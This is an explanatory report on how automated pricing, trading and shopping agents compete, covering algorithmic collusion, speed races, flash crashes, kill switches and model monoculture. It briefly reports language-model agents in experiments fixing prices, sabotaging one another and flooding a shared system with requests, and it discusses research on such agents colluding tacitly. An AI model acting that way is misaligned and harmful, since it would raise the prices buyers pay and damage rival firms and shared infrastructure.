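# Autonomous AI agents in economic competition: speed, coordination and attribution in markets and supply chains

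## What it means for machine agents to compete

Companies are leaving a growing share of their commercial decisions to software. Programs set the price of petrol, airline seats and goods sold online. They also trade securities, reorder stock, negotiate with suppliers and, on a small scale so far, shop for consumers. An agent here is a program that pursues a goal over many steps and acts (posts a price, places an order, makes a trade, sends a message) without a person approving each act. Agents compete when each one's profit depends on what the others do and each can observe and respond to the others' moves. Economists and competition authorities have studied this competition since at least the mid-2010s, mostly because they worry that pricing programs might jointly keep prices high without being instructed to.

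### Rules, learners and language models

The simplest agents follow fixed rules that a person wrote, such as "match the cheapest rival, but never go below cost plus 5%". They react quickly and predictably, but they improve only if someone rewrites the rules.

Learning algorithms set prices by trial and error. They try a price, record the profit, and shift towards the prices that earned the most. Much of the research concerns Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how much each action is worth in each situation. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) point out in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that Q-learning algorithms need long and costly training, and that competitors can easily exploit them.

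In a language-model agent, a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) makes the decisions, using written instructions, a set of tools and a record of past events. The model needs no training period in the market it enters, because its developer has already trained it on a large body of text. Fish and colleagues told their agents, in lay terms, to maximise long-term profit.

### Where agents are in use

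Pricing is the oldest of these uses. *AI and collusion* (2026), from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, traces algorithms in airline, hospitality and retail pricing back decades. Online shops followed. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a literature review, cites an EU survey from 2015–17 in which two-thirds of online retailers used pricing algorithms. That figure is old and counts simple rules together with more sophisticated software. A 2024 Italian competition authority inquiry into flights to Sicily and Sardinia, summarised in the OECD's *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025), found that most airline pricing tools still relied on rules and human control.

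Retail fuel is the best-documented case of the move from rules to learning. Pump prices can change several times a day, and the data company a2i Systems built a pricing algorithm for this market that German stations widely adopted (Harrington, 2024). The software became generally available in Germany in 2017, according to Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. With no public list of adopters, the researchers inferred adoption from abrupt changes in a station's pricing. An earlier version of their work found signs of it at about a fifth of roughly 16,000 stations.

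Language models have only begun to set prices. Fish and colleagues mention Delta and Virgin Atlantic among the airlines that have recently adopted generative-AI pricing tools, and cite a finding that the share of pricing jobs calling for AI has grown more than tenfold since 2010. In March 2026 the CMA still thought the current reality of agentic AI "may be modest".

Algorithms routinely place bids and trades on securities markets. Gary Gensler, while chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, pointed to evidence that machines were already cooperating in high-frequency trading, where programs trade in fractions of a second with no person involved.

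In procurement, the trade press reports that agents are past the trial stage. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (July 2026) describes agents negotiating supplier contracts and closing deals while companies work out how much authority to give them. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Take the Controls in Supply Chains* (September 2026) describes the time needed for supply-chain decisions shrinking from days to minutes. Neither article shows how common the practice is.

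The fraud-prevention firm Forter counted 197 times as many orders placed by shopping agents on its network between 26 and 30 November 2026 as in the 2025 peak season (*Agentic BFCM*, 2026). The payment processor Stripe recorded about $20 million of such orders over the same Black Friday weekend (Landymore, *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, 2026), compared with $40 billion in payments of every kind a year earlier, a ratio of about one dollar to 2,000. Both figures can be right, because agents placed almost no orders in 2025.

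Many more people take shopping advice from AI than let it pay for them. Bisaha (2026), in *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping*, reports a US National Retail Federation finding that 59% of shoppers planned to use AI for their holiday shopping over Black Friday weekend. Yet only 23% of adults trust it to handle transactions, according to Wahba (2026) in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*. Their caution looks reasonable. Visa sent 22 agents on 15 shopping trips each for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, and 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Retailers are preparing for agents anyway. MediaPost's *Walmart Defines Agent Shopping In Move Toward AI-Driven Retail* (2026) reports that Walmart published a gateway and terms of service for agent shopping in October.

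### Why sellers undercut each other

Nearly all research on competing agents uses two prices as benchmarks. At the competitive price, no seller gains by changing its own price alone (economists call this the Nash equilibrium of a single round). The monopoly price maximises the sellers' joint profit. Any price held above the competitive price is called supracompetitive.

When a shop raises its price, some customers switch to its rival and others buy nothing. An independent shop loses both groups, but an owner of both shops loses only those who buy nothing, because the rest buy from the other shop. The joint owner therefore charges more than independent owners would.

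The model that Fish and colleagues take over from earlier work on Q-learning makes this exact. Leaving out two scaling constants, the share of buyers who choose seller *i* is

exp((aᵢ − pᵢ)/μ) ÷ [Σⱼ exp((aⱼ − pⱼ)/μ) + exp(a₀/μ)]

where *p* is price, *a* is the product's quality, *a*₀ is the appeal of buying nothing, and μ measures how different the products seem to buyers. A seller with unit cost *c* and market share *s* who maximises its own profit sets *p* − *c* = μ/(1 − *s*). Two identical sellers maximising joint profit set *p* − *c* = μ/*s*₀, where *s*₀ is the share of people who buy nothing. Since 1 − *s* includes the rival's customers and *s*₀ does not, the joint mark-up is always the larger. With cost 1, quality 2, *a*₀ at zero and μ at 0.25, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92, and each seller earns roughly one and a half times as much at the higher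 price.

But the high price is hard to sustain, because a seller can gain by undercutting it. If one seller charges 1.92, the other earns the most by charging about 1.66, which takes much of its rival's business and yields about 1.85 times the competitive profit.

Rounder numbers, with a stronger temptation, make the logic easier to follow:

| What happens in the round | The seller's profit |
|---|---|
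| Both charge the competitive price | 100 |
| Both charge the monopoly price | 150 |
| It undercuts while the rival holds the monopoly price | 220 |

If the two sellers meet only once, each prefers 220 to 150, and the cartel collapses before it starts.

### When a cartel holds

The calculation changes when the sellers compete repeatedly. Suppose both charge the monopoly price until one undercuts the other, after which both charge the competitive price from then on. Let δ be the weight a seller puts on next round's earnings, so that 100 earned next round is worth 100δ now. This weight depends on the interest rate, the length of a round and the chance that the market will still exist.

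Staying in the cartel is worth 150 + 150δ + 150δ² + …, which adds up to 150/(1 − δ). Undercutting brings 220 now and 100 in every later round, or 220 + 100δ/(1 − δ). Staying is at least as good when

150 ≥ 220(1 − δ) + 100δ, that is, δ ≥ (220 − 150)/(220 − 100) = 70/120 ≈ 0.58.

At δ = 0.5 the undercutter comes out ahead, 320 to 300. At δ = 0.7 loyalty wins, 500 to about 453.

The threshold depends on how long the punishment lasts. Undercutting gains a seller 70 once and costs it 50 in each round of punishment, so one round at the competitive price doesn't deter undercutting, no matter how patient the seller is. If the sellers return to the monopoly price after two rounds of punishment, δ must be at least about 0.78 to deter it.

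Rivals also have to notice a price cut before they can punish it, which is one reason competition authorities associate collusion with transparent markets, frequent interaction and few firms, as the OECD notes. Transparency meant for customers can also help rivals. The UK's Fuel Finder scheme, described in *Explaining Fuel Finder* (Rijo, 2026), requires petrol stations to report price changes to an open data feed within 30 minutes. Drivers can use the feed to find cheap petrol, and a competitor's software could use it to spot a price cut.

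Meeting the condition makes a cartel possible but does not guarantee one. Two sellers who each expect the other to compete will keep competing at any value of δ. Much of the dispute over pricing agents is about whether they would move from competing to colluding without help.

Researchers measure how far a market has moved from competition toward monopoly with the profit-gain index, which is observed profit minus competitive profit, divided by monopoly profit minus competitive profit. If each seller in the example earns 140, the index is (140 − 100)/(150 − 100) = 0.8. An index of 0 means competition and 1 means a perfect cartel. A price war can push the index below 0. A lone undercutter would have an index of 2.4 in the one round when its price cut pays off, so the index means little unless it is averaged over sellers and over time.

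### Tacit and explicit collusion

An index of 0.8 does not show how the sellers reached it. In explicit collusion, rivals keep prices high through an agreement they communicate to each other, and they may use software to carry it out. In a 2016 case that the CMA recounts, people at two poster sellers agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon's UK marketplace, then used pricing software to apply the agreement.

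In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices high without any agreement or communication. Each seller watches the other's prices and responds to them, and the prospect of retaliation keeps both from cutting. Buyers pay the same as they would under explicit collusion, but the law treats the two very differently because it mostly prohibits agreements, not high prices as such.

Some of the literature defines collusion more loosely. Fish and colleagues, for example, use "algorithmic collusion" to mean any supracompetitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without human design. This definition is convenient in an experiment, but it includes agents that are merely bad at competing. A program that has never tried a lower price may keep its price high without tracking rivals' prices, and a rival could undercut it at no risk. To establish tacit collusion in the stricter sense, an investigator has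 to show that rivals would respond to a price cut.

Retaliation between pricing algorithms is hard to identify outside a laboratory, as the German fuel data show. Margins rose 28% in local markets with two stations when both adopted the software, according to figures quoted in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), and did not change at stations with no local rival. If the software had merely forecast demand better, the lone stations should have gained too, so competition seems to have softened. Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers who studied the German data, write that adoption "may have softened competition", but margins alone cannot show whether retaliation was the cause.

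### What counts as conflict

"Conflict" among economic agents has to cover more than hostility between rivals, because sellers who collude cooperate with each other at buyers' expense. The term includes price wars, which hurt sellers but may benefit buyers while they last, and harm to third parties, such as customers who pay a cartel's prices. It also includes deception, such as a false statement about stock or costs in a negotiation, and sabotage, meaning deliberate damage to another firm's operations.

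Competing can also mean excluding rivals. The OECD relays a Canadian concern about predatory pricing, which is selling cheaply to drive a rival out and raising prices afterwards. With detailed customer data, a firm's algorithm could offer low prices only to the customers most likely to switch and charge the others more, so the firm could recover its losses while the rival is still in business. A firm can also exclude a rival by blocking its agent. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, whose Comet browser can make Amazon purchases for its users, and won a court order blocking the browser. *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* (Manchon, 2026) reports that an appeals court vacated the order in August 2026 and that the case continues.

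How much this matters depends on three things. The first is how fast agents act, particularly their latency, which is the delay between an event and an agent's response. If agents respond quickly to a price cut, whoever cut the price has little time to profit from it. People also have little time to step in when an agent makes a mistake quickly. The second is how coordinated the agents are, whether by agreement, by watching each other, or only because their owners bought similar software. The third is attribution, which means establishing which system acted, on whose behalf, and whether it coordinated with others.

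Outsiders usually start with little evidence. In December 2025, Consumer Reports and Groundwork Collaborative had 437 volunteers buy the same groceries through the delivery service Instacart, and at one Washington supermarket a dozen eggs had four different prices, from $3.99 to $4.79. A shopper alone would have seen one price and had no reason to question it. Responsibility may be no easier to trace inside the company. Manchon uses the term "functional innocence" for how responsibility can disappear across a series of individually defensible decisions, until everyone involved can say in good faith that they decided nothing.

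## How reaction speed changes competition

Agents react at very different speeds depending on the market they work in.

| Agent or process | Typical reaction time | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Trading algorithms | Microseconds | Hardware and distance from the exchange |
| Blockchain bots | Under a second per bid, seconds per contest | How quickly messages spread, and the wait for the next block of transactions |
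| Language-model agents | Seconds to minutes | The time a model needs to read, reason and use its tools |
| Repricing software | Minutes to hours | How often the software checks rivals and updates prices |
| Physical deliveries | Days to weeks | Production and transport |

The times for language-model agents and deliveries are rough estimates. Sellers can pay for faster repricing. In a letter to the CMA, the economists MacKay and Brown describe a service that charges $249 a month to react to competitors within 90 seconds and $79 a month to reprice hourly. According to a US Federal Trade Commission lawsuit cited in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025), Amazon has estimated that it can detect price changes for thousands of popular products almost anywhere on the internet within hours.

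Speed matters mostly in comparison with rivals. An agent that takes an hour is fast if its competitors take a week, while a trading program that takes a millisecond is slow against one that takes a microsecond.

### The race to react first

When the price of S&P 500 futures (contracts tied to a US share index) jumps in Chicago, offers to trade related assets on other exchanges are briefly out of date. Fast traders rush to accept these stale offers, and the firms that posted them rush to cancel. Economists call this latency arbitrage, and it requires no private information. Exchanges process messages one at a time, so even if many firms see the price change at the same moment and use the same equipment, one of them comes first and takes the profit.

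*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) studied arbitrage between S&P 500 futures and a fund that tracks the same index. The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit per opportunity hardly changed. Competition had only raised the speed needed to capture that profit, and firms were spending heavily on microwave links, undersea cables and specialised hardware to keep up.

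Budish and his co-authors blame the design of the exchange. They propose frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for, say, a tenth of a second and executes them together at a single price. A trader who is 10 microseconds faster than its rivals then has an advantage only if news arrives in the last 10 microseconds of the interval, or about one time in 10,000. Otherwise, several traders bid for the same stale offer in the same auction, which pushes the price to its new level and leaves them little profit. In a letter to the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, Budish and colleagues also predicted that batching would make markets less prone to miniature versions of the 2010 flash crash.

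For years nobody could tell how much these races cost overall, because standard market data record trades and successful cancellations but not the losers' failed attempts. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, obtained all the messages that traders and the London Stock Exchange sent each other about the UK's 350 largest listed companies over 43 trading days in 2015, some 2.2 billion in total. The average share in the FTSE 100 index had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, a message that had arrived slightly later won because of random delays inside the exchange.

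Races accounted for about 22% of trading volume in FTSE 100 shares, and six firms won 82% of them. The average race was worth only about £2, but together the races cost roughly £5 for every £100,000 traded. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating them would cut the cost of liquidity, which is what investors pay to trade immediately, by 17%. Extrapolating from a single exchange, they put the sums at stake in share markets worldwide at about $5 billion a year. That estimate ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how close together two messages must be to count as a race. The amounts are significant for large investors, but ordinary savers would barely notice the cost, and electronic trading has made trading cheaper overall.

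Bots have also competed by paying to go first on decentralised exchanges, which are programs that run on a blockchain, a shared ledger to which computers add transactions in blocks. On Ethereum in 2018, a new block appeared roughly every 15 seconds, and the operators who assembled blocks put the transactions with the highest fees first. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) describes a contest that began when someone, probably by mistake, offered ten times the market rate for an obscure token. Two bots bid for priority, one sending 42 bids and the other 43. The contest was over in less than five seconds, but both bots kept raising their bids for almost nine seconds more, presumably because they had not yet received the result. The winner took about $267 and paid a fee of about $5, while the loser paid about $1.50 for its failed attempt. Winners of such contests kept most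 of the revenue on average, which led Daian and colleagues to suspect that bots were limiting their bids without having agreed to.

### Faster answers to a price cut

Speed also affects the prices customers pay, because a seller that undercuts a cartel gains less when its rivals respond faster. Suppose the profits of the two sellers in the earlier example are weekly, so undercutting earns an extra 70 a week while it lasts and the punishment costs 50 a week. Suppose also that the product has an even chance of going out of fashion each week, so a seller values profit a week from now half as much as profit today.

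| Time until the rival responds | Extra profit from undercutting | Punishment needed to cancel it (undiscounted) | Weight on profit one response time later |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 70 | 9.8 days | 0.50 |
| One day | 10 | 34 hours | 0.91 |
| One second | about 0.0001 | 1.4 seconds | 0.999999 |

If the punishment is permanent, the cartel holds when the weight in the last column is at least 0.58. It therefore holds when responses take a day or a second, but not when they take a week. With a one-second response, the undercutter may gain nothing, because hardly any shoppers would see the lower price before the rival matched it. Frequent pricing makes collusion easier to sustain when firms observe each other perfectly, a result that Brown and MacKay note is well established in economics.

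### One fast seller among slow ones

A difference in speed can raise prices even when no seller threatens to punish anyone. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, collected hourly prices for allergy medicines from Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens between April 2018 and October 2019. They do not reveal which results belong to which retailer. Two of the five could change prices within an hour, one changed them daily in the early morning, and two changed them weekly, just after midnight on Sunday.

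The two fastest retailers reacted to the slow ones. In the three days after a weekly retailer changed a product's price, they changed their own prices for it 13% and 34% more often than usual. They also charged less. For identical products, the daily retailer's prices were about 10% higher than the fastest retailer's, and the weekly retailers' prices were about 30% higher.

In Brown and MacKay's model, a slow seller knows that if it cuts its price, a fast rival will soon cut too and win back some of the customers. The slow seller therefore has less to gain from a low price and chooses a higher one. The fast seller then undercuts that price slightly, but still charges more than it would if both had set their prices at the same time.

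In their worked example, each seller has no costs and sells 1 − *p* + *r* units, where *p* is its own price and *r* is its rival's. If both set prices at the same time, each charges 1 and earns 1. If the second seller can instead respond instantly, its best response to a price *p* is (1 + *p*)/2, so the first seller expects to sell 1.5 − *p*/2 units. Because a price cut now gains the first seller only half as many extra sales, it raises its price to 1.5 and earns 1.125, while the fast seller charges 1.25 and earns about 1.56. If the fast seller can respond only halfway through the period, the first seller charges 1.2 and the fast seller charges 1.1.

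Both sellers gain from the difference in speed, so the slow one has reason not to catch up. If both could reprice equally often and neither had committed to a pricing rule, prices would fall back to 1. But if both commit to automatic rules that respond to each other's prices, prices can stay high even at equal speed. In the same example, if each seller sets its price at 1 plus a third of its rival's, both end up charging 1.5, the price a cartel would choose, and neither can gain by changing its rule.

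Using a model fitted to their data, Brown and MacKay estimate that pricing technology raised average prices at the five retailers by 5% and profits by 10%, compared with simultaneous pricing. The price gaps could have other causes, though. Differences in shipping and distribution costs don't seem to explain them, but the slower retailers may have customers who care less about price. Brown and MacKay also cite a 2025 study by Byrne and colleagues that supports the basic mechanism. It examined a fuel retailer that, after a legal settlement, could no longer quickly observe and respond to its rivals' prices, and found that differences in repricing frequency raise prices.

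Their own 2025 paper describes a stronger effect, which they call coercion. The fast seller also commits to a pricing rule for many periods, while its rival cares only about current profits. In one example, the competitive price is 1 and the cartel price is 2. The fast seller's rule is to charge 1.93 if the rival charges 2.15, and to undercut the rival at any other price. No other price would earn the rival more than 2.15 does. Customers pay about as much as they would to a cartel, and the fast seller earns 21% more than its share of a cartel's profit. These figures assume an instant response and complete commitment, which no real seller has, and the effect is weaker with less of either.

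### When rivals can see only noisy prices

All of these results assume that sellers can see each other's prices. *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (Sannikov and Skrzypacz, 2007) studies two firms that make the same product and choose how much to produce. Neither firm can see the other's output, only the market price, which depends on total output and random changes in demand. A low price might mean that the rival is producing more than its share or that demand is weak. To deter cheating, the firms have to start a price war whenever the price falls low enough, so some price wars will start when neither firm has cheated.

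When cartel members decide more often, they are more likely to misjudge whether a firm has cheated, because each decision rests on less information. Random shocks largely cancel out over a year but not over a day, so the evidence of cheating in one day's average price is about 19 times weaker (the square root of 365) than in a year's. A firm also gains less by cheating for a day than for a year, which helps the cartel. But as the intervals get shorter, the chance of a mistaken price war falls more slowly than the gain from cheating, so mistaken wars eventually use up all the profit from colluding.

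Waiting to judge a longer record of prices doesn't work if the firms can change output in the meantime, because they will react to the prices they have already seen. A firm can safely overproduce after a run of high prices, since a price war looks unlikely. After a run of low prices, each firm would like the other to make the output cuts needed to avoid a war. Both firms foresee this, so they overproduce from the start.

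In a numerical example, Sannikov and Skrzypacz find that a perfect cartel would earn 12.5% more than competing firms. If the firms adjust output 100 times a year, they can earn at most about 1.5% more. Very slow adjustment also hurts collusion, because a firm that cheats profits for a long time before the others can respond, so cartels do best at some intermediate speed. If firms could secretly choose their own speed, each would choose the fastest available and the collusion would collapse.

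The cartel in lysine, an amino acid, had this problem. Its members first tried to maintain a target price, but prices fell and they couldn't tell who was responsible. They then had a trade association collect each company's output every month, and any company that sold more than its share had to buy lysine from those that had sold less. The monthly figures showed which company had cheated and averaged out much of the noise.

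In *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo ran a laboratory game with noisy prices and varied how long players had to wait before changing their output. They found that with this noise, being able to react quickly no longer helped players collude.

Which result applies depends mainly on what rivals can observe. Competitors' software can read the prices that online shops and petrol stations post and identify which seller set them, so faster responses make price cuts less profitable. If one seller is also much faster than the others, prices can rise even among firms that care only about current profits. The impossibility result fits markets for uniform goods such as chemicals, where suppliers negotiate privately and see only a market price that moves continuously. It doesn't hold if someone regularly publishes each firm's sales, or if the signals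 clearly distinguish one firm's behaviour from another's. Personalised prices and private discounts could move online retail somewhat closer to the noisy case, because rivals' software could no longer read what most customers pay.

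## Sudden failures when agents react alike

Agents that respond to each other can also push prices to levels none of their owners wanted. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen looked on Amazon for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, but the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*.

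Adweek quotes the pricing rules that Eisen worked out by watching the prices. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Each rule makes some sense on its own. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper. Bordeebook may not have owned a copy, in which case it needed to charge enough to buy profnath's and resell it at a profit.

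The two rules together multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684 in every round. After *n* rounds a price is 1.2684ⁿ times its starting level, and it grows without limit because the product is above 1. If the product were below 1, prices would shrink towards zero or, if the rules also added a fixed amount, settle at a steady level. In the earlier example, where each seller charges 1 plus a third of its rival's price, each round reduces a price's distance from 1.5 to a ninth of what it was.

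Starting from $2,198,177.95, the price reaches about $18.7 million after nine rounds of repricing and $23.7 million after ten. The ten-round figure matches the peak of $23,698,655.93 that The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) reports for 18 April, when the seller profnath noticed and lowered the price. Starting from the price of the cheapest used copy, the price would take 57 rounds, or about eight weeks, to pass $23 million.

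A price ceiling in either rule would have stopped the loop. The episode was also easy to explain, because there were only two sellers and anyone could see both prices.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points on the day, or about 9%. The plunge started in E-Minis, a type of S&P 500 futures contract. Staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), later reconstructed what happened.

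At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in the shares it owned. The program placed orders at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. The sale took about 20 minutes. The company had sold that many contracts in a day once before, but that sale took account of price and time as well as volume, and it lasted more than five hours.

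High-frequency traders bought many of the first contracts. These firms hold positions only briefly, and between 2:41 and 2:44 they were selling too, while the price fell by about 3%. With few other buyers, they traded largely with one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the market's volume, but their net holdings grew by only about 200. The regulators' staff compared this passing of contracts back and forth to a game of hot potato. It was dangerous because it raised volume without bringing in new buyers, and the sell program sold faster when volume rose.

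By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Investors reducing their holdings, including the fund company, had sold about 80,000, while investors adding to theirs had bought only about 50,000.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers came back and the price began to recover. The sell program kept running in the rising market until 2:51.

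A second crisis began in individual shares at about 2:45. Many firms had set their trading systems to pause after unusually large price moves so that people could check whether the data were correct. Pausing was sensible for each firm, but when many paused together, some shares had almost no buyers left. Orders then executed at placeholder prices that nobody had expected to trade at, some as low as a cent and others as high as $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes before. By 3:00 most prices were back to normal.

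### Five years of explanations

According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, the regulators published preliminary findings after 12 days and a final report on 30 September. In the final report, they concluded that the fund company's program had set off the crash when investors were already nervous about European government debt.

CME, which runs the exchange where E-Minis trade, objected that 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume. Earlier, a firm whose E-Mini trades had drawn attention said the price had risen while it was trading, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*.

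*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and Tuzun, 2017) uses records that identify the account behind every E-Mini trade to examine the part high-frequency traders played in the crash. It found that these firms followed the same trading pattern during the crash as on the three days before. A strategy that had seemed harmless on ordinary days couldn't absorb a very large sale, and testing it on those days would not have revealed the problem.

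In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. They accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders that you intend to cancel before anyone can accept them. His software placed large sell orders above the market price and kept moving them so that they would not trade, which made it look as if many people wanted to sell. He pleaded guilty in 2016.

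The plea established that Sarao had manipulated the market, but not that he had caused the crash. The CFTC held him partly responsible for the imbalance between buy and sell orders that day. But he had switched off his program a few minutes before the steepest fall, and in 2017 Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin concluded that his orders were highly unlikely to have caused it. The sell program, the fast traders, the spoofing and the nervous mood could all have contributed, and nobody can rerun the afternoon without one of them to measure its effect. Investigators faced this problem even though they had far better records than most markets keep.

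### Knight Capital

A trading disaster can also come from a single firm's software. On 1 August 2012 the US trading firm Knight Capital introduced new software, but a technician failed to copy it to one of eight servers. On that server, a signal meant for the new program switched on an old one. The old program no longer kept track of how many shares it had traded, so it went on sending orders for about 45 minutes. Knight made more than 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and lost over $460 million.

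Most of the loss fell on Knight itself, and there was never much doubt about whose orders they were.

### Circuit breakers and kill switches

A circuit breaker pauses trading after a large price move. Soon after the flash crash, US exchanges proposed to pause trading in individual stocks whose prices moved by 10% or more within five minutes, according to Compliance Week. The US also had market-wide circuit breakers, but the fall on 6 May was too small to trigger them. Regulators later lowered the first threshold to a 7% fall in the S&P 500, which now stops trading for 15 minutes. The new rule halted the market four times in March 2020.

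A pause in trading interrupts the loop between programs that react to each other and gives slower investors time to place orders, so it has to last long enough for them to do so. A five-second pause was enough in 2010, but it would end before a typical language-model agent, let alone a person, had finished reading the news.

Pauses can also backfire. The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in 1994 that traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it, pushing the price towards the level that triggers the halt. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading in individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times, which made it harder to work out what the funds were worth.

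A kill switch stops one firm's or one system's trading and leaves the rest of the market open. That would have suited Knight's case, but shutting down a model that many firms rely on would be riskier because it could remove buyers as well as sellers.

### Many agents, one model

Monoculture, a term from farming, describes the use of many agents built on the same or similar models. A disease that kills one plant in a field of identical plants can kill them all, and a mistake by one agent may likewise be repeated by every agent that shares its model. Traders using the same formula can also make the same mistake, but copies of a language model may make the same choice even in a situation that nobody planned for.

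*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes many cases in which agents running on the company's Claude models made similar choices. When researchers started 30 agents at the same time and asked them to build a game together, 18 created a branch (a separate working copy of the code) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set topic, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When researchers asked a group of agents to each make something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program and ran into similar failures, although they could have talked to each other.

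Agents that behave alike can cause harm when they share a limited resource. In one experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They set up background programs that sent requests 30 times a second. This might help a single agent get ahead, but it stops working when every agent does it. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,500 requests. The system's limited capacity would have kept the number of jobs down anyway, so the ratio is mostly a measure of wasted effort.

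Anthropic suggests that a shared forum for agreeing on rules might prevent such floods. Its researchers also saw agents fix prices and sabotage one another. The experiments probably overstate how alike agents would be in a real market, because the agents all used the same model and had very similar instructions. Companies will give their agents different data and goals, and not all of them will use Claude. Anthropic still expects agents facing the same situation to behave much more alike than people would.

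### A simulated sell-off

Agents that think alike do not necessarily sell at the same time. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates a stock market in which AI agents manage many clients' savings. The agents are simple programs, but Kohli based how closely their opinions agree on measurements of real language models. The market consists of 20 large US companies, with price movements drawn from real returns between 1990 and 2022. In the main version, agents manage 5% of the market.

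Each agent forms opinions about the shares and chooses a portfolio. It updates the portfolio more often after large market moves because clients ask for advice then. It also checks the portfolio's risk every day and trades at once if needed. Half of the agents reduce their holdings when volatility rises above a target, and 30% halve theirs after a loss of 15%. The agents' outstanding orders move prices in proportion to the square root of their total size, so four times as much selling moves prices twice as far.

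Kohli first calculates how many independent opinions such a market contains. If the average correlation between investors' opinions is ρ, then *N* investors are equivalent to *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent ones, which approaches 1/ρ as *N* grows. Kohli assumes that 60% of the variation in opinions comes from the models and that 48% of that part is common to all models. One company had about 80% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, so two randomly chosen clients have about a 66% chance of using the same provider. The correlation is therefore 0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66) ≈ 0.49, and millions of clients are equivalent to about two independent investors. Even with very many equally popular providers, they would be equivalent to only about 3.5.

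Having all the agents use the same model hardly affects how far the whole market falls. In the worst 1% of five-day periods, the agents push the market down by 1.4% or more, and this figure is no higher when they share a model. The agents mostly have opinions about which shares to prefer, so they sell some and buy others. That can cause crowding in individual shares but not a general sell-off.

The risk rules cause general sell-offs because many agents respond to the same rise in volatility by selling on the same day. Kohli compared the agents with automated advisers with the same opinions that review each client once a month, on staggered dates. The agents' worst falls were about 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as the advisers'.

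The number of providers matters when only one of them makes a mistake. If false information makes the largest provider, with 80% of clients, too pessimistic, the market drops by about 1%. The same error at one of ten equally sized providers lowers the market by about 0.2%. If the false information reaches every provider, having ten of them gives no protection.

Kohli then tested several remedies:

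| Remedy | Change in the agents' worst market-wide falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | About zero |
| Large random changes to each agent's opinions | +12% |
| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% |
| Limiting agents' daily trading once it becomes heavy | −35% |
| Giving clients different risk settings | −52% |
| Slower trades, trading limits and different settings together | −63% |

The combination had no measurable cost for clients, but the random changes made agents trade far more and reduced clients' returns. Different settings worked best against rules based on volatility, and slower trading worked best against those based on losses.

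Kohli also modeled past crises with agents added. Agents with 10% of the market would have deepened the 2020 crash by 8.6 percentage points, or by 2.5 with the combined remedy. They would have made the 2008 low slightly shallower, because they sold early and started buying back before the bottom.

These results depend heavily on how Kohli set up the market. Kohli chose how many agents follow risk rules and gave the agents opinions mostly about which shares to hold. If real language models all advised clients to leave the stock market, monoculture would matter much more, as the test with false information suggests. The simulation also leaves out investors who would look for bargains during a sell-off, or see one coming and sell first.

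### What central banks and traders expect

Central banks have worried for some time about agents reacting alike. Kohli notes that in 2024 the International Monetary Fund and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, both raised herding and concentration as risks of AI.

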